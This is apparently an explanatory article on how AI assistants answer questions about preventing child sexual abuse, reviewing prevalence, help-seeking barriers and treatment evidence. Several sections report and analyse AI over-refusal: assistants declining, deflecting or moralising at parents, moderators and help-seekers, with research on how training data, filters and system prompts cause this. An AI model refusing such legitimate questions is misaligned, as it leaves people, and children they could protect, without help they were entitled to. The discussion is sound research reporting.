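# How AI assistants should answer questions about preventing child abuse

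## Who asks an AI assistant about preventing child abuse, and why might it refuse?

Child sexual abuse ranges from sexual messages and other acts without physical contact to rape. *Web-Based Initiatives to Prevent Sexual Offense Perpetration* (Hillert, Haubrock and colleagues, 2024) cites a meta-analysis of studies from 24 countries, which estimated that 8 to 31% of girls and 3 to 17% of boys experience it. Parents, schools, doctors and technology companies all have a role in preventing it, and sometimes so do people who fear they might abuse a child themselves. Some of them now take their questions to AI assistants, which are chat programs such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini that run on large language models.

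AI assistants sometimes refuse to answer questions about preventing child abuse. Refusing is right when an answer would help someone abuse a child, and assistants do receive such requests. But a worried mother and a would-be offender can use many of the same words, so an assistant that refuses because of the wording alone will turn both away.

### Who asks

There is little direct evidence on who asks AI assistants about preventing child abuse. Young people do bring private troubles to chatbots. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Prevention of Intimate Partner Violence* (Marcantonio, Vowels and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 survey of 1,058 adolescents and young adults, in which 13.1% had used generative AI for mental health advice, about two thirds of them at least monthly. Developers' own tests give some indication of who asks about child abuse in particular. The *Beam Model Technical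 Report* (2026) describes tests by Reflection, a company that releases models for anyone to download. The harmless prompts on child sexual abuse included disclosures by people who had suffered it, educational questions, and questions from parents who wanted to recognize grooming, which means gaining the trust of a child, or of the adults around the child, in order to abuse the child. Reflection developed these prompts with specialists, so they reflect the people a developer expects to ask, who may differ from those who actually do.

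Clinicians have reason to ask, because a family doctor is often the first professional to hear a patient admit to an attraction to children. For that reason, Lievesley, Swaby and colleagues (2022) surveyed 220 non-specialist health workers, nearly all British, in *Primary Health Professionals’ Beliefs, Experiences, and Willingness to Treat Minor-Attracted Persons*. A doctor with no training in the subject may well look for some before the patient's next appointment.

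Help-seekers, meaning people who ask for help because of their own sexual thoughts or behaviour towards children, have two broad motives, according to the literature that Lievesley and colleagues review. Some want to make sure that they never offend. Others want relief from loneliness, shame or suicidal thoughts, and surveys by the advocacy organization B4U-ACT suggest that this is the more common aim, at least among people willing to answer such a survey. Many are very reluctant to approach a professional because they fear stigma or being reported to the authorities. They may find it easier to confide in software. Hillert and colleagues describe Troubled Desire, an anonymous self-help app for people attracted to children; one study of its self-assessment data covered 4,161 users.

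Five invented questions give an idea of the range:

1. The parent's question: "My daughter is nine and has just joined a sports club. What warning signs of grooming should I know about?"
2. The moderator's question: "I work on safety for a chat app. Help me draft a policy for our reviewers on messages that sexualize children."
3. The partner's question: "I found sexual images of children on my husband's laptop. What do I do now?"
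4. The troubled adult's question: "I'm attracted to children. I have never acted on it and I never want to. Where can I get help?"
5. The emergency question: "The little boy next door is being hurt right now. What should I do?"

The images in the partner's question are child sexual abuse material (CSAM), which means images, video or other content that depicts the sexual abuse of children.

### Three levels of prevention

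Specialists sort prevention by when it happens. The scheme comes from public health, where primary prevention meant measures, such as vaccination, that act before anyone falls ill (*Incorporating Quaternary Prevention*). *Adapting a selective parent-focused child sexual abuse prevention curriculum* gives the version for child maltreatment. Primary programmes limit exposure to risk, usually across a whole population. Secondary programmes address identified risk factors before any maltreatment occurs. Tertiary programmes reduce the damage after abuse and try to stop it from happening again.

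Each level of prevention can be aimed at possible victims or possible offenders. A school lesson that teaches children to tell an adult about a bad secret is primary prevention aimed at possible victims. *Preventing Child Sexual Abuse and the Use of Child Sexual Abuse Materials* proposes primary prevention aimed at possible offenders, through social skills training from primary school onwards and better teaching about healthy sexual behaviour in secondary school. Perpetration prevention is work with people at risk of abusing a child, meant to stop a first or further offence.

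| Who asks | What they tend to want | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Parents | Warning signs; how to talk with a child about bodies and secrets | Primary, or secondary once a particular adult worries them |
| Teachers | Lesson material; how to respond when a pupil tells them something | Primary, or tertiary after a disclosure |
| Children | Whether something an adult did or asked for is all right, and whom to tell | Any of the three |
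| Survivors | Whether what happened was abuse; treatment; reporting | Tertiary |
| Partners and relatives of offenders | What to do about a discovery; whether children at home are safe | Tertiary |
| Content moderators | Policies; how to classify and report material | Primary for rules on contact with children, tertiary for existing CSAM |
| Researchers | Prevalence, risk factors, results of programmes | Any of the three |
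| Clinicians | How to treat a patient who discloses an attraction, an offence or past abuse | Secondary or tertiary |
| Help-seekers who have not offended | How to live with an attraction safely; where to find treatment | Secondary |
| Help-seekers who have offended | How to stop; what treatment and the law involve | Tertiary |

Existing services cover some groups in the table better than others. Hillert and colleagues found that most efforts to prevent sexual offences either teach potential victims to protect themselves or belong to the criminal justice system, while services for people at risk of offending are scarce. Purpose-built chatbots seem to have a similar gap. Marcantonio and colleagues reviewed 40 studies of AI chatbots and sexual or partner violence, published between 2017 and 2025. Twenty-six of them described purpose-built chatbots, and most of the applications served people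 after the harm had happened. The review excluded studies that dealt only with childhood sexual abuse, so it applies here only by analogy. Still, a general assistant that answers the troubled adult's question offers help that is scarce elsewhere and, if he is telling the truth, does so before anyone has been harmed.

### Attraction and offending

Pedophilia is a sexual attraction to prepubescent children. The term refers to the attraction, not to acting on it, although in ordinary speech "pedophile" often means "child abuser". Lievesley and colleagues use the clinical sense, in which the attraction must be a person's main one, typically to children between 3 and 10 years old.

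Research cited by Lievesley and colleagues indicates that only around half of the people convicted of sexual offences against children meet the clinical criteria for pedophilia. According to studies cited in *Viewing Time Behavior in a Diverse Sample*, men attracted mainly to adults may commit up to half of these offences, or slightly more. The figures come from convicted people, and many offences never reach a court, so the share among all offenders could be different.

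*Differentiating Men With Sexual Interest in Children* surveys several accounts of what drives the other half of offenders. Some abuse a child during a period of stress, isolation or heavy drinking. Others have little self-control and take whatever opportunity appears, and often commit nonsexual crimes too. A parent who learns to look only for a man with a fixed sexual interest in children would miss these offenders.

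It is well established that many people who are sexually attracted to children never abuse a child. The number of people with this attraction is much less clear. *Prevalence of pedophilia in a forensic psychiatric population in Switzerland* quotes estimates of around 3 to 5% of the general population, but the figures range from 2 to 24% depending on the definition, the method and the people studied. That range is too wide to support a firm count.

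Still, among people who have already offended, those with a sexual interest in children are more likely to offend again. *Viewing Time Behavior in a Diverse Sample* gives the effect as d = 0.32 (d is the gap between two groups in standard deviations), which is small by the usual convention. The attraction is therefore a risk factor, but a poor guide to what any one person has done. An assistant also can't assume that everyone who asks for this kind of help is attracted to children. *Acceptance of sexual attraction and its link to psychological distress* describes 238 men who had contacted a project for people attracted to children. Of these, 17% were attracted only to adults and had come because of other sexual preferences, crossed boundaries or past offences with a different motive.

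### Why a model refuses

After a language model learns to continue text, its developer trains it on example conversations. For safety, some of these pair a harmful request with a refusal, but they don't mark which part of the request is harmful. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for help with a fake testimonial video. The model should refuse because the video is fraudulent, but training can also teach it to associate refusal with harmless phrases in the same request, such as "Can you help me" and "create a video".

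Xue and colleagues tested the idea by taking harmful training requests and stripping out the harmful part, so that only an innocent remainder was left. They then trained a version of Llama 3, a small open model, from which someone had earlier removed most of the refusals. The training balanced two aims:

total loss = α × (loss on refusing harmful requests) + (1 − α) × (loss on answering harmless ones)

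Loss is the error that training tries to reduce, and α sets how much refusals count toward it. Before training, the model refused 3.6% of the innocent remainders. After training only on refusals (α = 1), it refused all of them. With α at 0.2, it still refused 71%, and 45% when the remainders were rewritten to be only loosely similar to the originals. The researchers counted refusals by searching for stock phrases, and their training was far cruder than a commercial developer's, so the percentages do not carry over to a current assistant, though the mechanism might.

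The wording of refusals in training data also affects how often a model refuses harmless questions. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) trained small open models on two versions of the same safety examples. One version opened with a stock apology before explaining what was wrong with the request, and the other gave only the explanation. Llama-3.1-8B, trained on the version with the apology, declined to explain how to blow up a balloon. It complied with 39% of a set of harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, compared with 71% for the model trained only on explanations. Removing the apology also slightly raised compliance on one of two harmful test sets, from 2% to 6%, while the other stayed at 2%. Kim and Kim conclude that training on the stock phrase leads a model to rely on surface words.

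Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, looked for the same confusion inside an older model, Llama-2-7B-Chat. Harmful requests and harmless lookalikes formed visibly separate clusters partway through the model's layers, but the clusters increasingly overlapped in deeper layers, closer to the output. Flattening a model's internal states into a picture can exaggerate overlap, but the researchers also compared training updates and found a consistent result. Updates from harmful examples were more similar to an update that teaches the model to refuse a harmless lookalike than to one that teaches it to answer.

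Large models show a related trade-off. In one stage of Beam's safety training, Reflection used five harmful tasks for every harmless one. During that stage, refusals of harmful requests rose by 8.3% in relative terms and compliance with harmless requests fell by 10.5%. A later stage restored most of the lost helpfulness but reversed some of the gain in refusals. In early versions, enlarging the model used for safety training from 100 billion to 501 billion parameters also nearly halved wrongful refusals, though the larger model handled harmful requests slightly less well.

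The problem is harder in child protection than in the textbook examples. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) uses "How to kill a python process", where "kill" has an innocent meaning that any programmer knows. In the parent's question, "grooming" refers to exactly what an offender does, and only the purpose of the question is different. A model that has learned to distinguish between two meanings of a word has not necessarily learned to distinguish between these two purposes.

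Many services run a separate classifier, a program that scores messages for risk and can block them before the model answers. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful prompts to each of 16 models. A safety filter blocked 2% of these requests and returned only an error. Those blocks may have been correct, since the prompts were harmful, but if a filter blocked the partner's question, she would get no explanation and no telephone number.

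The last common cause of refusals is the system prompt, the standing instructions that a company gives a model before the user's first message. *MinorBench* (2025) tested six models on requests unsuitable for children. Most refused fewer than 10% of the requests without child-safety instructions, but nearly all refused far more when the system prompt included explicit ones. A homework helper for schools might reasonably have such instructions, and it might then refuse a pupil who wants to tell it about abuse by an uncle. Changing the system prompt can also improve a model's answers. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, found room for improvement in some areas of child safety in its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, and addressed much of it by changing the system prompt on its own website. People who use the same models through another company's app may not get that change.

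### When a refusal is a mistake

Over-refusal means declining a request on a sensitive subject that is right to answer, or deflecting it without answering. Narrower definitions count only outright rejection. Chen and colleagues, for instance, write of harmless queries that a model mistakenly rejects. Such definitions leave out polite replies that help with something other than what the user asked.

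Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* scores refusals separately from "pivots", replies that do not do what the user asked but give real help towards another goal, such as safety resources. A pivot counts as a success if the request is harmful, but as a failure, just like a refusal, if the request is harmless. A reply to a harmless request that only asks for clarification passes. Kim and Kim also do not accept partial refusals or overcautious replies as genuine compliance.

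By that standard, giving the parent only a child-protection hotline number is an over-refusal, because she asked what to look for. Replying to the moderator with a paragraph on the gravity of child abuse is also an over-refusal, because the moderator still has no policy. "Please speak to a professional" doesn't answer the troubled adult, who asked where to find help. The tone of a refusal can make it worse for him. Li and colleagues found that the refusals they collected were mostly explicit and heavy with moral judgement, and they warn that this can leave users feeling shamed in sensitive cases. Their prompts were harmful, but a model that mistakes his question for a harmful one may well refuse in the same tone.

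The same reply can be a deflection or the right answer, depending on what the person needs. An assistant that tells a parent to ring the emergency services hasn't explained what grooming looks like, but it should give that instruction first when the person asking has a child in danger next door.

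## What keeps people who fear they may offend from seeking help?

Few people with a sexual interest in children seek professional help for it, at least outside the groups that researchers study most. *Formal help-seeking among community-based Czech individuals with sexual interest in minors* (Martinec Nováková, Krejčová and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 97 Czech adults who said the idea of sexual contact with someone under 15 aroused them. Only 12 had ever sought formal help over their sexual interests, and 66 said nobody knew about those interests.

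Other studies give much higher figures. Chronos, Jahnke and Blagden (2024), in *The Treatment Needs and Experiences of Pedohebephiles*, reviewed 40 studies of people attracted to prepubescent or pubescent children. In the median study, 42.3% would seek treatment and 46.5% had already done so. But most participants came from online forums for people with these attractions, and people who join them have already looked for support. The one study in the review that sampled the general population found that 13.9% were interested in treatment.

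### Seeing no need

The Czech researchers asked the 85 people who had never sought formal help why they had not, and let them choose more than one reason. Sixty-three said they did not need help. Fifteen said they could control themselves and would not harm anyone. Only five feared a report to the authorities, five expected a bad reaction from the professional, and two did not know how to find a competent one.

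Some of the 63 may not have thought of themselves as having a sexual interest in children, since they had only rated how arousing an idea was. One said that bisexuality needs no treatment. Others seemed to distrust therapists' aims, and one compared therapy to forcing a person who likes red to like blue.

Martinec Nováková and colleagues also asked all participants to rate the urgency of 17 possible concerns, from anxiety and self-esteem to the attraction itself. People who gave higher ratings were more likely to have sought help (β = 0.33, a small effect). Perceived stigma and attitudes to therapy were not statistically significant predictors of help-seeking, but with only 12 help-seekers in the sample, the study could easily have missed an effect. It also compared present worries with past behaviour, so it can't show that the urgency came before the help-seeking.

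A third of the people who said they needed no help still rated at least one concern as urgent. Across the whole sample, the most common urgent concerns were quality of life (18 people), anxiety and depression (17) and finding a partner (17). Only seven people urgently wanted to reduce their attraction to minors. Someone with these concerns might well ask an AI assistant about anxiety and mention the attraction only in passing. If the assistant then refuses to continue, that person loses help with the anxiety.

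### Shame, exposure and the law

Fear was a minor reason in the Czech survey but the main one in the studies that Chronos and colleagues reviewed. These results are compatible because a person who sees no need for help doesn't worry about what would happen if he asked for it, while forum members have often thought about it at length. They most often named fear of exposure and rejection, along with fear of the law. Many expected to lose their jobs, relationships and freedom if a therapist reported them or other people found out. Cost, distance and not knowing where to go also kept people from seeking help.

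*Identity under threat* (Nemcová, Schreier and colleagues, 2026) examines shame through anonymous chat interviews, about two hours long on average, with 32 people who used CSAM. All had come to Project Bridge, an EU-funded project that offers online help. Participants described constant fear that their families or the police would find out. Some had thought of suicide, and some were afraid of harming a child in future, in a few cases their own. The researchers had assessed all 32 as at low to medium risk of abusing a child in person, so the interviews provide little evidence about more dangerous offenders.

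These fears push people both towards help and away from it, because a man who is terrified of losing his family has strong reasons to stop and to tell nobody. Anonymity makes it easier to seek help. *Self-Help Seeking for People Concerned About Their Thoughts and Behaviors Regarding Children* reports that people with these concerns were already turning to websites and helplines for privacy before the COVID-19 pandemic. Almost half of the 12 Czech help-seekers in the paper had consulted websites, and few had gone to a professional. An AI assistant is a natural next place to ask, but the conversation may be less private than the user assumes.

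### Clinicians who turn people away

People who do approach a professional have mixed experiences. In one survey that Chronos and colleagues reviewed, 53.5% of those who had been to counselling described it as positive and 46.5% as negative. Positive accounts tended to involve a therapist who listened without judging and knew something about the subject. In negative accounts, therapists reacted with disgust, broke confidentiality or abandoned a client who had just admitted being attracted to children. Some participants said that a professional had reported them to the police or social services.

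Clients and therapists may also want different things from treatment. Participants in the community studies mostly wanted help with depression, anxiety or stigma, and some resented therapists who saw them chiefly as a danger to children. Therapists put more weight on helping clients control their behaviour. Both priorities are reasonable, since a therapist can't ignore a possible risk to a child, and a client who came about depression may leave if nobody treats it.

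A survey of 220 non-specialist health workers by Lievesley and colleagues suggests that the problem is often a lack of confidence among these workers. Seventy-seven of them had heard a patient disclose an attraction to children. On a scale from 1 to 6 (midpoint 3.5), those 77 averaged 4.56 for willingness to treat such patients, and those who had never had such a patient averaged 4.10. The workers without this experience felt much less competent, however (2.64, against 3.55), and both groups doubted that they had anywhere suitable to refer people. Only 23% of the general medical staff and 43% of the mental health staff could identify the correct definition of pedophilia.

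Fear of being reported also has some basis. A clear majority of the professionals without such patients (103) said they would report a patient to another agency for the attraction alone, which does not normally justify breaking confidentiality. Lievesley and colleagues then described an imaginary patient, Luke, who has sexual thoughts about children, no criminal record and no wish to offend. On average, respondents rated their agreement that they would report him to the police at 2.64 out of 6, and that they would tell a local safeguarding team, which looks into possible abuse, at 4.07. When Luke was described as a schoolteacher, the averages rose to 3.71 and 5.08. So a patient like Luke may overestimate the chance of being reported to the police, but he is right to suspect that the professional will tell someone else.

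These professionals had agreed to take a survey on the subject and were responding to hypothetical cases. Those who ignored the invitation may be less willing to help. Lievesley and colleagues also cite interviews and surveys in which people convicted of sexual offences said health professionals had turned them away when they asked for treatment.

### Offending as a reason for wanting help

Much of the writing on barriers to seeking help focuses on people who are attracted to children but have never harmed a child and don't want to. Some people who seek help fit this description, but many have already offended.

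Salter, Whitten and colleagues (2026), in *A Descriptive Study of the Attitudes, Characteristics and Behaviours Differentiating Men*, surveyed 4,918 men in Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States in late 2022. They classed a man as having a sexual interest in children if he agreed with any one of six statements, for example that the lowest age he typically found attractive was 15 or younger. Of the 642 men (13.1%) who met this definition, 43.8% wanted help, and 41.9% reported at least one sexual offence against someone under 18, more often online than in person.

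The researchers used odds ratios to compare the men who wanted help with those who did not. The odds of something are the share of people it applies to divided by the share it does not apply to, and an odds ratio of 1 means the two groups do not differ. The percentages in the table are rough estimates, calculated from the odds ratios and the rates among all 642 men.

| | Odds ratio (99% confidence interval) | Men who wanted help | Men who did not |
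|---|---|---|---|
| Any sexual offence against a minor | 2.78 (1.68 to 4.59) | about 56% | about 31% |
| Viewing CSAM | 2.10 (1.14 to 3.89) | about 26% | about 14% |
| Sexual contact with a minor | 1.68 (0.91 to 3.09) | about 21% | about 14% |
| Married or living with a partner | 1.75 (1.01 to 3.04) | about 71% | about 58% |
| Working with children | 1.83 (1.09 to 3.06) | about 36% | about 23% |

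In the study by Salter and colleagues, men who wanted help were about 1.8 times as likely to have offended as men who did not, which is a large difference. They write that these men were almost three times more likely to have offended, but that figure compares odds. The difference in sexual contact was not statistically significant, though the confidence interval is wide enough to include a substantial difference.

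Men with more support from a partner, family or friends were also more likely to want help. Each extra point on a seven-point support scale went with roughly 30% higher odds. Anxiety and depression scores were unrelated to wanting help, which is surprising because forum members often name distress as their reason for seeking treatment.

Salter and colleagues infer from this pattern that many of these men want help because they would lose their families and reputations if they were discovered. This is plausible and fits the interviews by Nemcová and colleagues, in which stable relationships made it easier for people to engage with support. But the survey did not include questions about the men's motives, and it can't show whether the offence came before the wish for help. The finding about work with children is just as ambiguous. Salter and colleagues suggest that some men may have sought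 such jobs in order to offend, but also that men who see children every day may be more aware of the danger they pose.

One of the survey's six statements was about being concerned by sexual feelings towards under-18s and wanting information and support. Some men were therefore included in the group because they said they wanted help, which probably inflates the 43.8% and may affect the comparisons. The researchers also counted any sexual contact between an adult and someone under 18 as an offence, including contact between a 19-year-old and a 17-year-old partner where this is legal.

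However, helpline records also suggest that many people who seek help have already offended. Stop It Now is an anonymous helpline for people worried about their own or someone else's behaviour towards children. According to studies cited by Salter and colleagues, between half and four fifths of the people who contact the British service about themselves say they have already committed a sexual offence against a child. Research on treatment needs can't correct for this, because only five of the 40 studies that Chronos and colleagues reviewed were limited to people who had never offended.

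The troubled adult in the earlier example says that he has never acted on his attraction. Other messages will be more like "I keep looking at sexual pictures of children and I want to stop." An assistant that helps only people who have done nothing would turn away more than half of the men in Salter's survey who wanted help, if the rough estimate is right. It would also turn away the people whose next offence is most likely. The case for answering them does not depend on sympathy, since children benefit if the man stops. (Whether the available programmes do stop people is a separate question.)

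Past offending changes what a good answer looks like. In Salter's survey, the men who wanted help were less likely than the others to excuse abuse by spreading the blame, but more likely to hold beliefs that play down its consequences. Some of the people Nemcová and colleagues interviewed called their CSAM use an addiction or a trick of the brain. One argued that he did no harm because he never paid for the material or shared it. The same person could express real guilt and make excuses in a single conversation, so an assistant that offers only comfort may agree with the excuses.

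### What a refusal by an assistant might add

No known study examines what help-seekers do after an AI assistant refuses them, so any harm to this group has to be inferred. Many people with a sexual interest in children have told nobody. Those who think about asking for help often expect rejection and prefer to start somewhere anonymous. A refusal from an assistant could confirm what they expected, and some might then not ask anyone else. There is reasonable evidence for the secrecy, the fear of rejection and the preference for anonymity, but the step from a refusal to giving up is the weak part of the inference.

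The closest evidence comes from people with other problems. Siddals, Torous and Coxon (2024), in *It happened to be the perfect thing*, interviewed 19 people aged 17 to 60 who used AI chatbots for their mental health. Most found the chatbots patient and kind, but most had also run into safety measures, such as scripted warnings and advice to see a professional. Some took these replies as a rejection when they most needed support. An 18-year-old said it was like losing "your last chance to talk to people". A woman with depression told the chatbot that she had already called a crisis line and it hadn't helped, but the chatbot kept referring her to professionals. Another user began to avoid anything that might trigger a warning.

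In *Generative AI chatbots like ChatGPT can act as an “emotional sanctuary”*, Siddals told Dolan (2025) that these rejections were the only distressing experiences his participants reported. But the sample was small, and the participants were volunteers who had already had several long conversations with a chatbot. Most of them used Pi, a chatbot built for friendly conversation, and the interviews are more than two years old. The interviews were also not about fear of offending. A person who already expects disgust might take a scripted reply harder than these participants did, or might be so used to rejection that it makes little difference.

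Specialists in child protection have similar worries about children who ask for help. *Beyond "I Can't Help With That"* (2026) draws on the concerns of child-safety experts who judged chatbot replies, and concludes that refusal, which benchmarks treat as the safe baseline, can itself cause harm. The experts also criticized some supportive replies, because a true but frightening statement could scare a child out of seeking help. A warning about prison might do the same to an adult seeking help if it is the first thing he reads.

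Questions about suicide are another parallel. In 2025, 404 Media's *ChatGPT Answered 'High Risk' Questions About Suicide, New Study Finds* reported on a comparison of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. ChatGPT often answered high-risk questions directly but was reluctant to answer low-risk ones, such as where someone with suicidal thoughts could find good resources online. Current models may behave differently, but the example shows that an assistant can fail to answer a request for help like the troubled adult's, and that caution with such requests does not guarantee caution with more dangerous ones.

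One refusal may often do little harm. A man who gets no answer can still type the same question into a search engine, and a refusal that includes the number of an anonymous helpline may be all he needs. The majority in the Czech survey, who saw no need for help, would never have asked. Refusals are likely to harm mainly people who don't know that such helplines exist, or who have only just found the courage to ask. Besides the answer, they would lose a conversation that might have led them to a therapist. A 60-year-old man interviewed by Siddals and colleagues said that talking to a chatbot had helped him to seek out a human therapist and to feel comfortable speaking to one.

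## Do prevention programmes for people at risk of offending work?

The evidence that treatment stops people from abusing children is weak, but there is better evidence for smaller effects. In randomized trials, an online course slightly reduced the time people spent viewing CSAM, and a drug lowered men's scores on a scale of risk factors. For most other programmes, researchers have only compared people who finished treatment with how they were before it. Before contacting anyone, a help-seeker may well ask an assistant whether treatment works, and an honest answer depends on what these studies measured.

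### Germany's Prevention Project Dunkelfeld

"Dunkelfeld" means "dark field", a German term for crimes that authorities never learn about. The Charité, Berlin's university hospital, started the Dunkelfeld project in 2005 and advertised for people who were attracted to children and wanted help. Participants can remain anonymous, and German confidentiality law forbids therapists from reporting past offences that patients admit. The project has since grown into a network of 13 treatment centres under the slogan "Kein Täter werden" ("Don't become an offender").

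*The German Dunkelfeld Project* (Beier, Grundmann and colleagues, 2015) describes about a year of weekly three-hour group therapy sessions, with six to ten men in each group. The treatment is mainly cognitive behavioural therapy, which works on the thoughts and habits that lead to a behaviour. The men learn to recognize risky situations, cope with stress without turning to sex, question beliefs that excuse abuse, and plan for relapse. Doctors can add drugs that reduce sexual drive. The therapists do not try to change the men's attraction to children.

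The researchers had planned a randomized trial but gave it up because demand came from all over Germany, there were few therapists, and they were uneasy about the suffering and possible harm a long wait might cause. Instead, they compared 53 men who had finished treatment with 22 who had waited about a year for a place. They put the waiting group together afterwards from men who happened to have completed the questionnaires twice. The treated men were about five years older on average, and more of them were attracted to prepubescent children. The treated group also included only men who had stayed to the end. Of 319 eligible men, 142 had declined treatment and 38 had dropped out.

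After treatment, the men reported less loneliness, fewer beliefs that excuse abuse and more confidence that they could control their urges, but their self-esteem had fallen. The waiting men's scores did not change significantly. Beier and colleagues conclude that therapy can alter risk factors and "reduce related behaviors". The second part of that conclusion goes beyond their results:

- Of 25 treated men who had ever abused a child, five (20%) reported doing so again during therapy, in one case with physical contact.
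- Of 32 who had ever used CSAM, 29 (91%) reported further use.
- Of the 21 who had never used CSAM, five (24%) reported using it for the first time.

The treated and waiting groups did not differ significantly in how many men offended again. The researchers suggest that some men may have learned about online offending from others in their group. The therapists' manual also had a plan for threats of direct abuse but none for CSAM, which may have implied that CSAM mattered less. A later version has separate groups for different offences and directly targets CSAM use.

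The finding on risk factors also has a problem, because Beier and colleagues mostly compared each group with its own earlier scores. A significant change in one group and none in the other does not show that the two changes differ, especially when the second group is less than half the size. Mokros and Banse reanalysed the data and compared the changes directly. According to *A Feasibility Study of a Canadian Child Sexual Abuse Perpetration Prevention Program* (Stephens, McPhail and colleagues, 2026), they found a small average effect in favour of treatment but no significant difference between the groups. With 75 men, the study was too small to show whether the therapy helped a little or not at all.

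### What happened to the men later

The Berlin team later looked for men who had finished treatment at least a year earlier. *Preventing Child Sexual Abuse and the Use of Child Sexual Abuse Materials* gives results for 56 of the 110 eligible men, about six years after treatment on average. Twenty-six had abused a child before treatment, and two of them (7.7%) did so again during the follow-up. With so few men, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 2.1% to 24.1%. None of the 30 men without a history of abuse reported abusing a child. CSAM use was much more persistent.

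| | Before treatment | After treatment | At follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men who used CSAM | 46 (82%) | 35 (63%) | 42 (75%) |
| Men who used the two most severe kinds | 34 (61%) | 17 (30%) | 18 (32%) |

The fall in severe material is the most encouraging result, but the study had no control group, and the severity was unknown for a few men each time. Less severe material also exploits a child. The men's attitudes to CSAM were still better at follow-up, but their beliefs about direct abuse had moved back towards where they started.

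König (2025) argues in *The German 'Dunkelfeld' Approach* that such figures cannot show that the project prevents crime. More than half of the men who completed treatment are missing from the follow-up, and people who disengage from treatment are generally more likely to reoffend. Because participants are anonymous, researchers can't check what they say against criminal records. König also fears that treatment may make some men worse. He cites a meta-analysis in which treatment focused on risk increased reoffending among low-risk offenders, and points out that 48 of the 56 men reported continuing or new offending.

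The Berlin team replied in the same year. In *Preventing Child Sexual Abuse in the ‘Dunkelfeld’*, Beier, von Heyden and colleagues (2025) argue that criminal records miss most of what the project is trying to prevent. In a study of 165 men from the same treatment network, 39% of those who had used CSAM reported using it again, and 14% of those who had abused a child reported further abuse. König himself notes that none of this led to a prosecution. The Berlin team also disputes that these men are low-risk, because the usual risk scales did not predict what they reported doing.

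König is right that the follow-up can't show a benefit, but it can't show harm either, because fewer men used CSAM at follow-up than before treatment. The first-time users in the 2015 study are more worrying, but there were only five. Better evidence may come from an independent evaluation of the German centres, planned for 2018 to 2026, which includes a randomized trial of the Berlin therapy. That trial also relies on self-reported offending and risk factors, so it would address only some of König's objections.

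### Online help for people who view CSAM

Prevent It is an anonymous eight-week online course developed at the Karolinska Institute in Stockholm. In *Effects of internet-delivered cognitive behavioral therapy on use of child sexual abuse* (2022), Lätth, Landgren and colleagues tested it on 160 people who had viewed CSAM in the past week. Most came from forums on the Darknet, a part of the internet where users are hard to trace. Few had been convicted of a sexual offence.

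The researchers randomly assigned half of the participants to Prevent It and half to a placebo course. Both courses had eight modules, with videos, homework and written feedback from the same therapists. Prevent It taught people to analyse what led to their viewing, manage impulses and work towards other goals. The placebo covered related subjects, such as stress and the law, but left out the techniques meant to change behaviour. Few participants guessed that they were in the placebo group, which is hard to achieve in psychotherapy trials.

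The main outcome was how many hours people said they had spent viewing CSAM in the past week. It fell more in the Prevent It group (d = 0.18, p = 0.017), and the difference was about the same a month later (d = 0.20). These effects are small. When compared week by week, the groups differed significantly at only two of nine points.

There are several reasons to be cautious even about a small effect:

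- **Many people left.** Only 37 of the 80 people assigned to Prevent It answered the main question at the end of treatment, against 50 in the placebo group. A month later, the numbers were 16 and 24. Only 14 people finished the last Prevent It module.
- **The groups started at different levels.** The Prevent It group began at 6.7 hours a week on average and the placebo group at 4.8, so the Prevent It group had further to fall.
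- **There was no untreated group.** The researchers had planned a waiting list, but an outside monitor left it out of the randomization by mistake. Nobody can tell how much people would have improved without any course.

About half of those who answered after treatment had not viewed CSAM in the past week. This was true in both groups, so the trial provides no evidence that Prevent It makes people more likely to stop completely. An assistant that told a help-seeker "half of the people who take this course stop" would imply an effect that the trial did not show, and would ignore everyone who left.

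According to UKE, the university hospital in Hamburg, a revised version of Prevent It is available in English, Swedish, Portuguese and German. UKE says the first version "proved to be effective", which is more confident than the trial justifies. There is little other evidence on online programmes. Hillert and colleagues found 18 studies of online programmes to prevent sexual offences, published from 2013 to 2023. Six reported randomized trials, of which only the Prevent It trial concerned offences against children. A later paper, *Engagement in a web-based intervention for individuals who committed sexual offenses* (2025), still describes studies of effectiveness as scarce.

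The Charité's Troubled Desire app illustrates that reaching people is easier than showing that a programme helps them. The app offers self-assessment and self-management training in seven languages. Beier and colleagues found that among users who reported a sexual interest in children, 41.5% said they had abused a child at some point and 72.8% said they had used CSAM. The app therefore reaches many people who pose a real risk, but a review of the field by Hillert and colleagues found no published data on whether it changes users' behaviour.

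### Drugs that reduce sexual drive

Doctors have long used drugs that lower testosterone to treat men at high risk of offending, but usually without evidence from randomized trials. Degarelix, a prostate cancer drug, cuts testosterone to very low levels within about three days. *Effect of Gonadotropin-Releasing Hormone Antagonist on Risk of Committing Child Sexual Abuse* (Landgren, Malki and colleagues, 2020) reports a trial in which 26 men received a single dose and another 26 received a placebo. All 52 had a diagnosis of pedophilic disorder and had contacted PrevenTell, a Swedish helpline for people worried about their sexuality.

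The researchers had no validated way to measure risk in men without convictions, so they made their own score. It gave 0 to 3 points for each of five things: pedophilic disorder, sexual preoccupation, poor self-regulation, low empathy, and the man's own estimate of what he might do if he could avoid being caught. After two weeks, the average fell from 7.4 to 4.4 with degarelix and from 7.8 to 6.6 with placebo. The estimated benefit of the drug was 1.8 points (95% confidence interval 0.5 to 3.2), rising to 2.2 points at ten weeks.

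Before the trial, the researchers defined a clinically significant reduction as 5 points. The drug achieved this only among the men with the highest starting scores, and each group had only three such men. It clearly affected two parts of the score, pedophilic disorder and sexual preoccupation, but not empathy or self-regulation. A man's score for pedophilic disorder could also fall by a point because his attraction no longer distressed him, even if his behaviour had not changed.

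At ten weeks, 15 of the 26 men given degarelix said they were not attracted to minors, compared with three in the placebo group. The difference is striking, but the treated men's testosterone was still very low, and the trial does not show what happens when it returns. Many of the men could probably also guess which injection they had received, because 22 of 25 on degarelix had a reaction at the injection site, compared with one of 26 on the placebo. Guessing could have affected the results, since much of the score depends on what the men report about themselves.

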